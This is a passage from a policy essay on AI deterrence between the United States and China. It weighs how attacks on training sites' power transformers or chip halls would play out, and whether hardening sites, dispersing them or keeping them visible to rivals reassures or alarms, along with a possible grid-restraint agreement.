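Repair times could also affect how an exchange of attacks develops. If China and the United States each lost the transformers for one training site and had no spares, China would probably recover well over a year sooner, although the United States could close much of the gap by moving its order up the queue. If each lost a hall full of advanced chips instead, the United States would probably recover first.

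Each side would therefore do better to retaliate against whatever the other finds hardest to replace. The United States might answer an outage by attacking a data hall, which it would regard as causing an equal delay. China might see that attack as an escalation from a reversible act to a destructive one. Because the two countries have different shortages, they might not agree on what counts as a reply "in kind."

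Threats may also come from countries without leading AI projects. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since it cannot otherwise compete. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* describes a similar case, in which a nuclear power with no AI industry might threaten both leaders to gain time and a place in negotiations. Neither leader could deter such a country by threatening its training sites, so they would have to rely on other punishments and on finding out which country was responsible.

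### Whether better protection would reassure or alarm

Hendrycks and Khoja warn that fortification could look like a bid for dominance, while Mazarr and Frelinger and Mueller argue for resilience. Both positions can be right, but about different measures.

Spare transformers and better ride-through are the measures least likely to cause alarm, since they help everyone on the grid and don't hide what a training site is doing. Dispersed sites with their own power plants, second grid connections and hidden locations would cause more alarm, because their owner could continue a training run through almost any limited attack.

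Removing a frightened rival's mildest options may also leave it with only the worst ones. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers a future in which better surveillance makes covert sabotage impractical. A country that still wanted to stop a project might then think about firing missiles at the data center, at the risk of nuclear war. For people who favor MAIM, Delaney therefore lists the recommendation that AI companies not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into their projects and don't need to resort to missiles.

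That is a large risk to take for stability. A network that lets in Chinese intelligence may also let in criminals, and a utility that left a weakness for a foreign government to use would be endangering its customers' electricity supply. The argument is more plausible for visibility than for vulnerability, because a developer could let inspectors check what its computers are doing and still secure its substation.

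Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite approach, in which the United States would promise massive retaliation, harden its sites, and make it hard for a rival to judge the state of its AI or know where to strike. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear limits on both sides. Secrecy is the part most likely to alarm a rival, since a government that can't see a project may assume the worst.

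Protection also takes time to build, so a rival that expects an American site to be nearly independent of the grid in 2028 may see 2027 as its last chance to act. Developers have an obvious commercial motive for building onsite plants, which should make the construction less alarming to the rival, but the rival would still face that deadline.

An agreement between the United States and China could reduce the danger to civilians even if the two countries still disagreed about AI. In *Secure Power*, Stefanick (2020) proposed that they agree on restraint in each other's grid networks. The agreement would build on broader principles about civilian infrastructure that they had already discussed, and could provide a basis for stable relations in a crisis. Stefanick thought negotiators could write it without contradicting the American strategy of operating actively in cyberspace. Since then, the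 evidence of Chinese intrusions has grown and the Pentagon has discussed new tools for use against China's grid, so such an agreement would be harder to reach and to trust.

If training sites share the public grid, a promise to leave the grid alone would protect the sites too, so supporters of MAIM would have to choose between making that promise and keeping the threat to attack the grid. If the sites have their own power plants, the two governments could put homes and hospitals off limits and still leave each other's AI projects exposed.
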